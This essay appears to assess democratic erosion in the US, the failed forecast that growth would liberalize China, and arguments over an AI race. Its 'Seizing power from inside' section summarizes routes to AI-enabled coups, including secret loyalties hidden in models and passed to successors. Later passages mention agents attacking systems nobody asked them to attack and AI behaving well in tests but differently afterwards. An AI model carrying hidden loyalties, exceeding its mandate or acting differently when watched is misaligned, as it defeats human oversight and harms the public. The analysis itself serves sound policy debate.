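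Bright Line Watch has also found that its experts overestimate the chance of bad events, and it now publishes adjusted versions of their forecasts. Ordinary people also change their judgements in hindsight. Democrats rated American democracy at 62 during 2024, but when asked in July 2026 to look back at that year, they gave it 52.

V-Dem's method is more careful. Typically five or more experts answer each question separately, and V-Dem gives its 2025 score a range of 0.51 to 0.62, all of it well below 0.75. But the range reflects disagreement among the experts, so it cannot reveal a bias they share. The score also uses the 2024 election for every question about how elections work, so it includes nothing from the midterms.

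Some of the evidence is a matter of record, although its meaning is open to dispute. The forecasting site Metaculus lists 37 events that would suggest democratic decline, and 11 had happened by August 2026. The president had pardoned or shortened the sentences of at least ten people connected to him, and the government had opened investigations into at least five leading universities. Part of the executive branch had also disobeyed a federal court's ruling, but the court was willing to hold it in contempt.

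The decline is too large and too well supported by such events for bias alone to explain, but its exact size is much less certain.

### Inequality and erosion

Income inequality might help predict when the checks on a president weaken. Rau and Stokes, in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied 22 countries where elected leaders weakened courts, legislatures, the press or elections between 1995 and 2020. Inequality was the most reliable predictor of this erosion. They estimated the chance of it happening in a given year at 4 percent for a country as equal as Sweden, 8.4 percent for the United States and 31 percent for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in their data. Wealth gave some protection in some of their tests, and the age of a democracy gave none.

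They suggest that unequal societies become more polarized, and that voters who feel left behind lose faith in institutions and tolerate leaders who attack those institutions. Inequality still mattered after they allowed for polarization and when they compared each country with its own past.

The 8.4 percent figure includes years in which erosion was already under way. Episodes lasted nine years on average, so the chance that a new one begins in any given year is much lower. The figure is also slightly below the average of about 9 percent for all the democracies in the study, which suggests that America's risk of erosion is ordinary for a democracy. Erosion usually stopped short of dictatorship. Of the 22 countries, only Venezuela had become an autocracy by 2020.

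*Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that America's difficulties were predictable even though few people predicted them. This claim calls for the same caution as explanations of China written after the event. Rau and Stokes also chose to examine inequality as a possible cause partly because of what had already happened in America.

Forecasts of the next few years differ by a factor of about 40. On average, Bright Line Watch's experts gave an 8 percent chance that by 2032 Americans would be unable to vote their leaders out. Treisman's estimate for 2016 would imply about 0.2 percent over six years. The experts tend to be pessimistic, and people asked to divide 100 percent among four outcomes rarely give any of them less than a few percent. But Treisman's model leaves out everything that has happened since 2016. The right figure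 is probably between the two.

The experts also thought that much depended on the 2028 presidential election. They expected a rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins. The gap between the best and worst outcomes is 23 points, as large as the gap between America and Britain today. Even if the experts exaggerate the gap, nobody can forecast the quality of American democracy in 2032 without first guessing who will win in 2028.

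### Seizing power from inside

A lasting AI lead would make the historical odds less relevant. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally has always needed thousands of soldiers, officials and police to cooperate, and Treisman's data cover only periods when leaders needed that cooperation.

*On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* argues that artificial superintelligence would "by strong default" end liberal democracy, even if it did exactly what its makers intended, because Congress and the courts might be unable to enforce their orders against whoever controlled it. If Congress ordered the head of a government AI programme to hand over its systems and the head refused, Congress could normally rely on marshals and, in the end, soldiers. If the systems could defeat both, Congress could not enforce the order. A court would face the same problem with a president or a company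 executive who controlled such systems, so democracy would survive only as long as that person allowed it to.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways someone might get into that position. A head of state or company chief could openly replace staff or soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone involved in training could hide a loyalty in systems that appear to serve everyone, and those systems could pass it on when they help build their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover while nobody else has comparable help.

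Participants in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online discussion, disagree about how likely this is. One thinks a conspiracy inside an AI company would need many capable researchers who were willing to commit a terrible crime, trusted each other not to cut them out and told no one. Another replies that AI systems could do the researchers' work, so the chief executive might need few human accomplices or none. The first argument is convincing for today's companies, which employ thousands of people, but it becomes weaker as AI takes over more of their work.

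The United States could lead its foreign rivals in AI without one person gaining control at home. Several American companies are developing advanced AI, and they could check one another and the government. Davidson and colleagues want to preserve this balance by giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems. They also propose training AI to refuse to help with a coup and having outsiders inspect it for hidden loyalties. Congress and the courts could require all this while AI developers still depended on them. If they waited until a system could overpower the police, they could not make its owner comply.

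Timing is also the main difficulty for people who trust democracies to correct themselves. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that markets and democratic government remain the best way to manage even a very distant future with advanced AI. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism but did not foresee how elections, welfare states and new kinds of work would ease them. They cite the break-up of Standard Oil as an example of a democracy dealing with a company that had grown too powerful.

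That correction took about four decades. John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. The company never had the means to resist the order by force. Goldstein and Salib accept that institutions may need radical changes, since anyone who could copy AI voters cheaply could swamp an election. But they mainly argue that liberal institutions are the best choice, not that they will survive. If someone used AI to seize power within a few months, the slow process they admire might never start.

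### A tradition of changing its values

One participant in the online discussion argues that an American lead would be safer than a Chinese one because the United States has a stronger tradition of "shifting values over time", which plausibly lowers the risk of lock-in. Another adds that American voters would get a few more chances to change direction before anyone's values became permanent.

American history offers much support for this. The country abolished slavery, gave women the vote, ended legal segregation and legalized same-sex marriage, all under a constitution whose framers would have been astonished by most of these changes. Americans can campaign openly for further changes, which Chinese citizens mostly cannot do. This is an advantage, because a society that lets people argue against its current values is more likely to discover which of them are wrong.

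But this advantage is smaller than it first appears. China has also changed its values, as when it turned from Mao's economics to Deng's, although its leaders decided on that change and ordinary people had little say. And America has moved backwards as well as forwards. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 but only about 1,300 in 1904, after the state rewrote its constitution to exclude them. Most Black people in the South could not vote freely again until the 1960s. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* examines five earlier periods, including this one, when many Americans feared for their democracy. The country eventually recovered from this one, but it took about seventy years.

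Many of the improvements also depended on leverage that AI could weaken, and a tradition of reform would not much help people who had lost that leverage. Slavery ended only after a civil war in which some 200,000 Black men served in the Union's army and navy. The bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, pressured a company that needed Black passengers' fares.

A country that is open to changing its values can also adopt worse ones, including the belief that its values should stop changing. An elected majority might decide that its own principles were too important to leave to later voters and use AI to make them permanent. Americans' habit of revising their values lowers the risk of lock-in only while it lasts, and nobody has shown that it would last once people could use AI to end it.

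### One constitution, many possible values

If America remains open to change, that openness makes its future values harder to predict. Goldstein and Salib make a related point about economies, which is that nobody could have foreseen the job of ultrasound technician when coal mining was a common job. They consider this unpredictability a strength of liberal societies, which find solutions that no planner would have thought of. But it also means that a healthy democracy's values in a hundred years may be harder to predict than those of a regime that forbids dissent.

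Knowing the written rules doesn't solve the problem, because courts can change how they interpret them. In 1896 the Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment's promise of equal protection allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 it held that the same words forbade segregation in public schools. An AI system built to enforce the Constitution would therefore need instructions about whose interpretation to follow, and those instructions would depend on who was giving them at the time.

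The Constitution also might not be the starting point. The participant who praised America's tradition of change said an American AI might instead follow the wishes of the Trump administration, the writings of the country's founders, the views of the leaders of Google or OpenAI, or the general opinion of the English-language internet. These differ at least as much as the aims of successive American governments do.

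Who would control an American AI lead also depends on when it arrives. The White House changed parties in 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025. If an American government had gained a lasting lead in 2016, Barack Obama would have controlled it at first, followed by Donald Trump in 2017. China has had one leader since 2012, so a forecaster could more easily name the person who would control a Chinese lead in the next few years. A forecast for America has to cover a wider range of people, and it is least certain in the case that matters most, in which whoever holds office when the lead arrives never has to give it up.

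## What the failed forecast does and does not imply for AI strategy

People who agree that the forecast about China failed draw different lessons from it for AI. Some conclude that democracies must build the most powerful AI before China does. Others reason that if experts misjudged China this badly, nobody can know what China or its democratic rivals would become once AI had transformed them, so there is no good reason to prefer either side. A calmer view is that closed regimes tend to open eventually, and that China's might open even with a lead in AI. One could also conclude that no government should gain power that nobody could later take away.

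All of these arguments rest partly on one failed forecast, so it helps to know how much a single failure can show.

### How far one failure should move belief

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose that in 1995 someone had 70 percent confidence in a theory that growth liberalizes countries, and that this theory gave China an 80 percent chance of liberalizing politically by 2025. The other 30 percent went to a rival theory, which put the chance at 15 percent. China did not liberalize. The growth theory had given that outcome a 20 percent chance and the rival had given it 85 percent, so confidence in the growth theory should now be:

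(0.70 × 0.20) ÷ (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.85) = 0.14 ÷ 0.395 ≈ 0.35

The person's confidence in the growth theory falls from 70 to about 35 percent. They should now think the rival theory more likely, but they have no reason to discard the growth theory. They should put the chance that another country just like China will liberalize at 38 percent, down from about 60.

How much a person's confidence in the growth theory should fall depends on how strongly the theory predicted that China would liberalize and how firmly the person believed it beforehand. Someone who started out 95 percent sure of the theory should still be 82 percent sure of it. Confidence should fall much less for a theory that gave China only a slightly better chance of liberalizing than its rival did. Anyone who went from being certain that growth liberalizes countries to being certain that it never does has overreacted.

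The "rival theory" in this example also combines several explanations with different implications for AI. If China stayed closed mainly because of Xi Jinping's choices, a successor with a lead in AI might still open the country. If it stayed closed because the party controlled the army, the press and every large organization, AI would probably strengthen that control. The failed forecast makes both explanations more likely but doesn't help much in choosing between them.

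The failed forecast is also relevant only to how a one-party state behaves as it gets richer through ordinary economic growth. It is not evidence about whether a lead in AI would last, whether engineers can keep advanced AI under control, or whether China would use a lead against other countries. Any choice of AI strategy depends at least as much on those questions.

### The argument that democracies must lead

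In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, wrote that American policymakers had expected free trade to liberalize China as it grew richer. This "very much didn't happen", he wrote. He also cited other disappointed hopes, including the belief around 1900 that war was over and the early optimism about the internet and the Arab uprisings. He concluded that the link between progress and democracy is loose, and that AI would not favour democracy unless people made it do so.

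Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing the supply of chips, building quickly and keeping key equipment from its adversaries. Its stick would be military superiority, and its carrot would be a share in the benefits of AI for countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and would eventually do better to accept the same terms. At best, he wrote, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

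Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Growth will not make China free in time.
2. An autocracy with the most powerful AI could make its rule permanent or dominate other countries.
3. Democracies can gain a lead large enough to prevent this.
4. Trying to gain that lead will not create a worse danger.
5. The leading democracies would use the power better, and would remain democracies.

The failed forecast supports only the claim about growth, which needs little support. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. Almost nobody, even among believers in modernization theory, expects China to be a democracy by then. The argument would be about as strong if Rowen had predicted democracy by 2060 and his forecast could still come true.

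Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) says the main danger of a leading autocracy is that powerful AI could end its dependence on human enforcers. This is a good reason to fear for people in China, but it does not show that China would try to rule anyone else. A Chinese government with a lead in AI might attack its rivals, become wealthy enough that other countries imitate it, or only make itself secure at home, and each would call for a different response. China has one acknowledged overseas military base, in Djibouti, and last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. But it threatens to take Taiwan by force, and its restraint elsewhere may partly reflect weakness. In 1895 the United States had a tiny army and had seldom fought beyond its own continent, but three years later it took the Philippines from Spain.

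It is also unclear whether a lead in AI models would give a country military dominance. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions whether a small advantage in models would outweigh factories, energy, minerals, alliances and engineering talent. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh them, he sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

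The evidence that democracies can build a large lead is mixed. Anthropic thinks America could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if it closed the gaps in its chip export controls and stopped Chinese companies from "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the answers. It cites an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese chip maker, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts America's present lead at only six to nine months, although America has roughly seven times as much computing capacity. Anthropic blames smuggling, other loopholes and distillation for keeping the gap so small. That may be right, but the gap would also be small if ideas spread faster than chips. A two-year lead would be a durable advantage only if AI improved itself fast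 enough in that time to put the leader out of reach.

### Would trying to lead make things worse?

A government that arms itself for defence can frighten its rivals into arming too, which leaves everyone less safe. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for ignoring it and argues that hostility towards China helps create the danger he wants to avoid.

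The Chinese reaction to his later writing gives this some support. After Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger", Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted a Chinese technology commentator, Xiang Ligang, who called the language hostile. Xiang also saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. A letter from a freelance policy adviser, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), cited research which found that the public becomes less willing to work with an adversary against a common threat after hearing that adversary described negatively. The letter concedes that the research was about the public, not the leaders who would negotiate. *Global Times* belongs to the Communist Party, so its reaction is weak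 evidence of how Chinese officials would behave in private. Its charge of commercial motives is fair, since Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but that doesn't show Amodei's argument is wrong.

Amodei answers that a lead makes caution possible. If America were two years ahead, he told ChinaTalk, it could spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe, whereas two evenly matched countries would each be afraid to slow down. A large lead does have this advantage, but two things could stop anyone from using it. First, American companies also race one another, and a wide gap with China would not make OpenAI, Google or Anthropic any less afraid of being overtaken at home. Second, while the gap was widening, Chinese leaders would see their position getting worse, and they would then have the strongest reason to sabotage American AI development or take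 risks to catch up.

The premise Amodei himself has qualified most is that democracies can be trusted. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked the groups most likely to use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of both other autocracies with large data centres and AI companies such as his own. He argued that AI tools need so few operators that a democratic government could get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and spies on its own citizens, and that some democracies were already letting those safeguards erode. He would forbid governments to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and was particularly worried that a handful of people might one day control an army of drones.

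These limits would have to bind a government that was gaining the means to ignore them, and checks on the American president have already weakened. The case for a democratic lead therefore depends on putting the limits in place first, and the failed forecast about China does nothing to ensure that.

### Amodei's position in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Amodei no longer wanted democracies to build AI as fast as they could. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian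 ones.

Amodei still wanted America to stay ahead. According to Global Times, his September essay said that restrictions on China could widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal "speed limits" on AI that improves itself but rejected a halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping its export controls.

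The leader can slow down and stay ahead only if it has time to spare or the follower slows down too. A six-month pause in America alone would use up most or all of a lead of six to nine months. Amodei's plan therefore relies heavily on effective export controls, Chinese cooperation, or both, and Chinese officials may be less willing to cooperate with a government that is trying to deny them chips. In the 2025 interview, Amodei doubted that the two countries could agree on much unless someone produced compelling evidence that AI endangered everyone. The two governments have since made a modest start by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

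### A new forecast that AI will loosen autocracies

In his 2024 essay, Amodei made a forecast that resembles the one whose failure he pointed out. He wrote that if democracies control the most powerful AI, AI "may actually structurally favor democracy everywhere". He gave free information and a better quality of life "a good chance" of gradually tilting the world towards democracy.

In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, the political analyst Anders Corr (2025) welcomed this as a way to change China without a war. As he understood the plan, democracies would first offer Beijing AI-enhanced goods and services if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan, India and its neighbours in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms.

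| Source of change | American officials in the 1990s | Amodei in 2024 | What happened in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Phones, foreign radio and the internet | AI services that autocracies cannot block or monitor | The party kept control, and many people with access to foreign news ignored it |
| Prosperity | A middle class that wants a say | Better health, education and mental well-being | The middle class grew and stayed mostly quiet |
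| Outside incentives | Access to the American market | A share in the benefits of AI | The party took the trade and resisted political conditions |
| Organization | People who no longer depend on the state for work and housing | An expert adviser for dissidents in every pocket | Police broke up groups with members in more than one place |

The new forecast improves on the old one in two ways. Clinton assumed that internet censorship would fail. Amodei says only that free information undermines authoritarian rule "as long as the authoritarians can't censor it", and argues that they might not be able to because democracies would have better AI. He also has an answer to the problem that most people don't go looking for banned news. He imagines an AI more skilled than Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian ruler Slobodan Milošević in 2000. Such a system could help people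 discover that their neighbours were also unhappy with the government, which is the knowledge that Chinese censors try hardest to suppress.

But a government that can't block a signal can still punish people for receiving it. North Korea has never managed to keep out smuggled South Korean films, so it imprisons people who watch them. Chinese police could treat the use of an unapproved AI system the same way, and they would have plenty of warning, because the party takes such forecasts seriously and acts to defeat them. This is a particular problem for Corr's version, because Beijing would have to accept the first half of a bargain when it could already read the second half. Corr thinks the benefits might be so great that Beijing would lift its censorship voluntarily. But in 1989 Deng and his colleagues were prepared to accept isolation to keep control, although they weren't being offered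 anything as valuable as cures for most diseases.

Prosperity might also strengthen the party for years before weakening it. Amodei describes 20 percent annual growth in the developing world as a "dream scenario". Growth at half that rate helped make the party popular in the 2000s. If new medicines and cheap energy arrived under an agreement with Beijing, the party would distribute them and take the credit.

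Chinese people would also have to believe the offer. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, reports on a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu wanted everyone to have open, cheap access to the most advanced AI and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He is only one engineer, but he belongs to the educated, outward-looking group that the 1990s forecasters expected to look to America.

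The most serious problem with the forecast is that it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own warning about AI replacing human enforcers. Milošević fell because the police mostly stood aside when crowds marched on parliament. If machines did the policing, an AI as good at organizing protests as Srđa Popović could fill the streets of Beijing and the government could still survive. The forecast therefore depends on keeping autocracies from acquiring AI that is good enough for repression. That AI may not have to be the best in the world, and Chinese models are already less than a year behind the best.

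Amodei hedged his forecast more carefully than Clinton in his bolder moments. He expected a long fight with no guarantee of victory, and wrote that humanity was heading towards democracy "at least as a statistical tendency". But he gave no date or number, so the forecast will be hard to score. Someone whose confidence in the growth theory has fallen to 35 percent should not start with 70 percent confidence in a new theory that relies on many of the same causes.

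### The argument from equal ignorance

Scepticism about forecasts can also lead people to conclude that they have no grounds for preferring one of the two governments. They may reason that experts are bad at predicting regimes' values, and that a lasting lead in AI would change the winner more than any event since the industrial revolution, so neither country's record would be much of a guide to what it would become.

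Forecasts have a poor record but are not useless, and they are better over short periods. This is a problem for the argument that the winner's present values are irrelevant. If its values became permanent within a few years of its gaining the lead, they would probably resemble the ones it holds today, and its present record would be a fairly good guide. If they took a century to settle, that record would be a poor guide, but people would have had a century to change course. Present values can be irrelevant only if they drift a long way before becoming fixed, which could happen but is a narrower case than the argument suggests.

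In both the United States and China, AI would probably make whoever controlled it less dependent on everyone else. But the countries' different starting points would still matter, because an American president would have to get past courts, state governments, elections and several competing AI companies, while a Chinese leader would face few such obstacles. Some of these American defences have weakened recently, and they could fail, but they are still better than none.

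It is also a mistake to infer indifference from ignorance. Suppose people could score the long-run future under each of two governments from 0 to 100, and every score within a government's range was equally likely. The ranges are invented.

| | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Government B | 0 | 70 | 35 |

Both ranges are so wide as to be almost useless as predictions. Government B would turn out better than Government A about 32 percent of the time, but A is still the better bet, by 15 points on average. Indifference between them would make sense only if there were a reason to think the averages were equal, and ignorance alone is not such a reason.

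A defender of the argument can reply that nobody can justify even these ranges. If we knew only that A's average lay between 30 and 60 and B's between 20 and 50, we couldn't tell from the numbers which was better. This fairly describes how little anyone knows about the distant future. It means the choice has to rest on something other than a calculation, such as which government would be easier to correct, but it doesn't show that the governments are equal.

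People will also disagree about which country is Government A. Americans can vote out their government and Chinese people cannot, but Kenyans and Indonesians have no vote in either country. They may care less about freedom of speech in the United States than about how each country treats foreigners, and they might remember the American invasion of Iraq. China's record abroad since 1979 has been less violent, though it has also had less power to use.

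Even someone who is sure that government A would be better than government B needs to estimate how dangerous an AI race would be before supporting one. Suppose the outcome scores 50 if A gains the lead and 35 if B does. If nobody races, each is equally likely to lead, so the expected score is 42.5. Racing would raise A's chance to 80 percent and the expected score to 47 if people kept control of AI, but it could also lead to them losing control altogether, with a score of zero. Racing is then worse than not racing if it adds more than about a 10 percent chance of losing control.

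### The argument from long time spans

Franco's dictatorship in Spain lasted 36 years, martial law in Taiwan 38, the rule of Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party 71 and Soviet communism 74, but all of these systems eventually opened. On this record, a Chinese lead in AI might be a long misfortune rather than a permanent one, and people who talk about lock-in may be treating the next few decades as the whole future.

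A list of regimes that opened leaves out the ones that haven't. The Chinese Communist Party has now ruled for 77 years, longer than any of the four, and North Korea's ruling party for about as long. It is also much easier to show that regimes end than that they open, since one autocracy often replaces another. Iran's 1979 revolution replaced the shah with a government of clerics, and Freedom House rates post-Soviet Russia Not Free. China itself is the clearest case. Its dynasties fell repeatedly over more than two thousand years, but emperors ruled until 1912, and warlords, a nationalist dictatorship and the Communists followed.

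All these governments also needed people to work, fight and inform for them. A regime with a lasting AI lead might not need them, and its chance of liberalizing could then shrink from year to year.

An opening also would not undo what came before it. If the party destroyed Uyghur culture over three generations, a liberal government in the fourth could apologize but not restore it. The leading state might also make its most important choices early, such as who owns newly valuable resources or what aims to build into AI systems that will run for centuries. Its successors might have to live with those choices even if they were free.

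The argument is most useful for correcting estimates of how much is at stake. It applies to an American autocracy as much as to a Chinese one, so it gives no reason to prefer either country. But if losing the race might not be permanent, it is worth taking less risk to avoid losing. In the invented example, suppose the chance of an eventual opening raised Government B's average enough to halve the gap between the two governments. An added disaster risk of about 5 percent, rather than about 10, would then be enough to cancel the benefit of racing. The argument would justify ignoring who wins, however, only if it showed that openings remain likely after rulers stop needing their people, and there is no history of that to draw on.

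### The argument for keeping power reversible

If nobody can predict how either government would use a lasting lead, it makes sense to keep the ability to change one's mind. In the example of the two invented governments, committing to Government A for good gives an average score of 50. Waiting until each government's character was clear and then choosing the better one would raise the average to about 56. The gain comes entirely from the cases in which B turns out better, so it would disappear if A were certain to be superior. Poor forecasts therefore strengthen the argument for keeping the choice open, although they weakened the case for betting on either country.

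Those six points are available only if people can recognize which government is better and still act on what they learn. A population whose ruler controlled its sources of information might never discover its mistake. Waiting could also prolong a rivalry between two armed powers. If that rivalry lowered the score by more than six points, through war or hasty development, committing to A would be better.

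A balance of power between countries might not keep power reversible within them. Amodei warns of a world like the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several great powers have advanced AI, none can conquer the others, and each represses its own people, who have no comparable AI to resist with. American and Chinese leaders might both find this arrangement comfortable. Keeping power reversible for ordinary people would require domestic limits on each government, which foreign rivals can't easily impose on a nuclear power.

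A balance of power might be impossible to maintain. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up, and governments trying to preserve the balance would have to restrain the leader before that happened. But a body strong enough to restrain any government could itself become the irreversible power people wanted to avoid. Some permanent commitments may also be worth making. Few people, for example, would want to keep legal slavery as an option. Avoiding lock-in therefore makes more sense as a strong presumption than as an absolute rule.

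The physicist Max Tegmark has argued that racing for AGI would itself be irreversible. His *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei's 2024 essay, calls the entente a "suicide race". He thinks both countries would lose as soon as either built AGI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up stronger than its rival. He reasons that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, that both will then cut corners on safety, and that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He expects the result to be an "eternal 1984" ruled by a machine rather than the "eternal 1991" Amodei described.

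If Tegmark is right about control, the politics of the winning country hardly matter, and neither does the old forecast about China. A reader who commented on the essay saw that the main disagreement is over which is more likely, losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule. China's history is relevant only to the second. Corr reports that in 2023 Amodei put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Racing adds only part of that total danger, but the estimate is large enough that the added part could plausibly exceed the 10 percent limit in the invented example.

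Tegmark judges that AGI will come first, but he has not proved it. Amodei objects that people who argue this way treat a vague story about incentives as conclusive, and that AI systems have repeatedly surprised those who reasoned about them from first principles. But he agrees that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, and in 2026 he called for slower progress, which moved him closer to Tegmark's position on speed. They still disagree about whether to stop short of AGI and how much it matters who gets there first.

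Instead of a race, Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular purposes such as medicine or driving. Each country would set safety standards for its own companies, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft, and companies could not deploy AGI until they had shown with numbers that it was safe. He gives the example of jet engines, which regulators expect to have less than a 0.0001 percent chance of failing per hour of flight. The United States and China would adopt such standards out of self-interest, and then have good reason to press everyone else to do the same.

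This plan's great merit is that it does not depend on China becoming freer or on America staying free. Both governments need only want to avoid losing power to a machine. But the comparison with aircraft is weak in two ways. Engineers can run an engine for thousands of hours and count the failures, whereas an AI system might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. And a country gains little by letting its airlines fly unsafe planes, but its leaders might expect to gain a great deal by secretly building AGI if they thought they could control it. The plan therefore needs inspections that both sides trust, and leaders on both sides who take the danger seriously.

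Governments can favor reversible steps before settling all of this. An export ban is fairly easy to undo, since a president can lift it if relations improve or if it does more harm than good. Governments can also change course after placing outside evaluators in AI companies or passing laws that expire unless legislators renew them. They could not do so after building an automated army that obeys one person, because only the person it protects could disband it.
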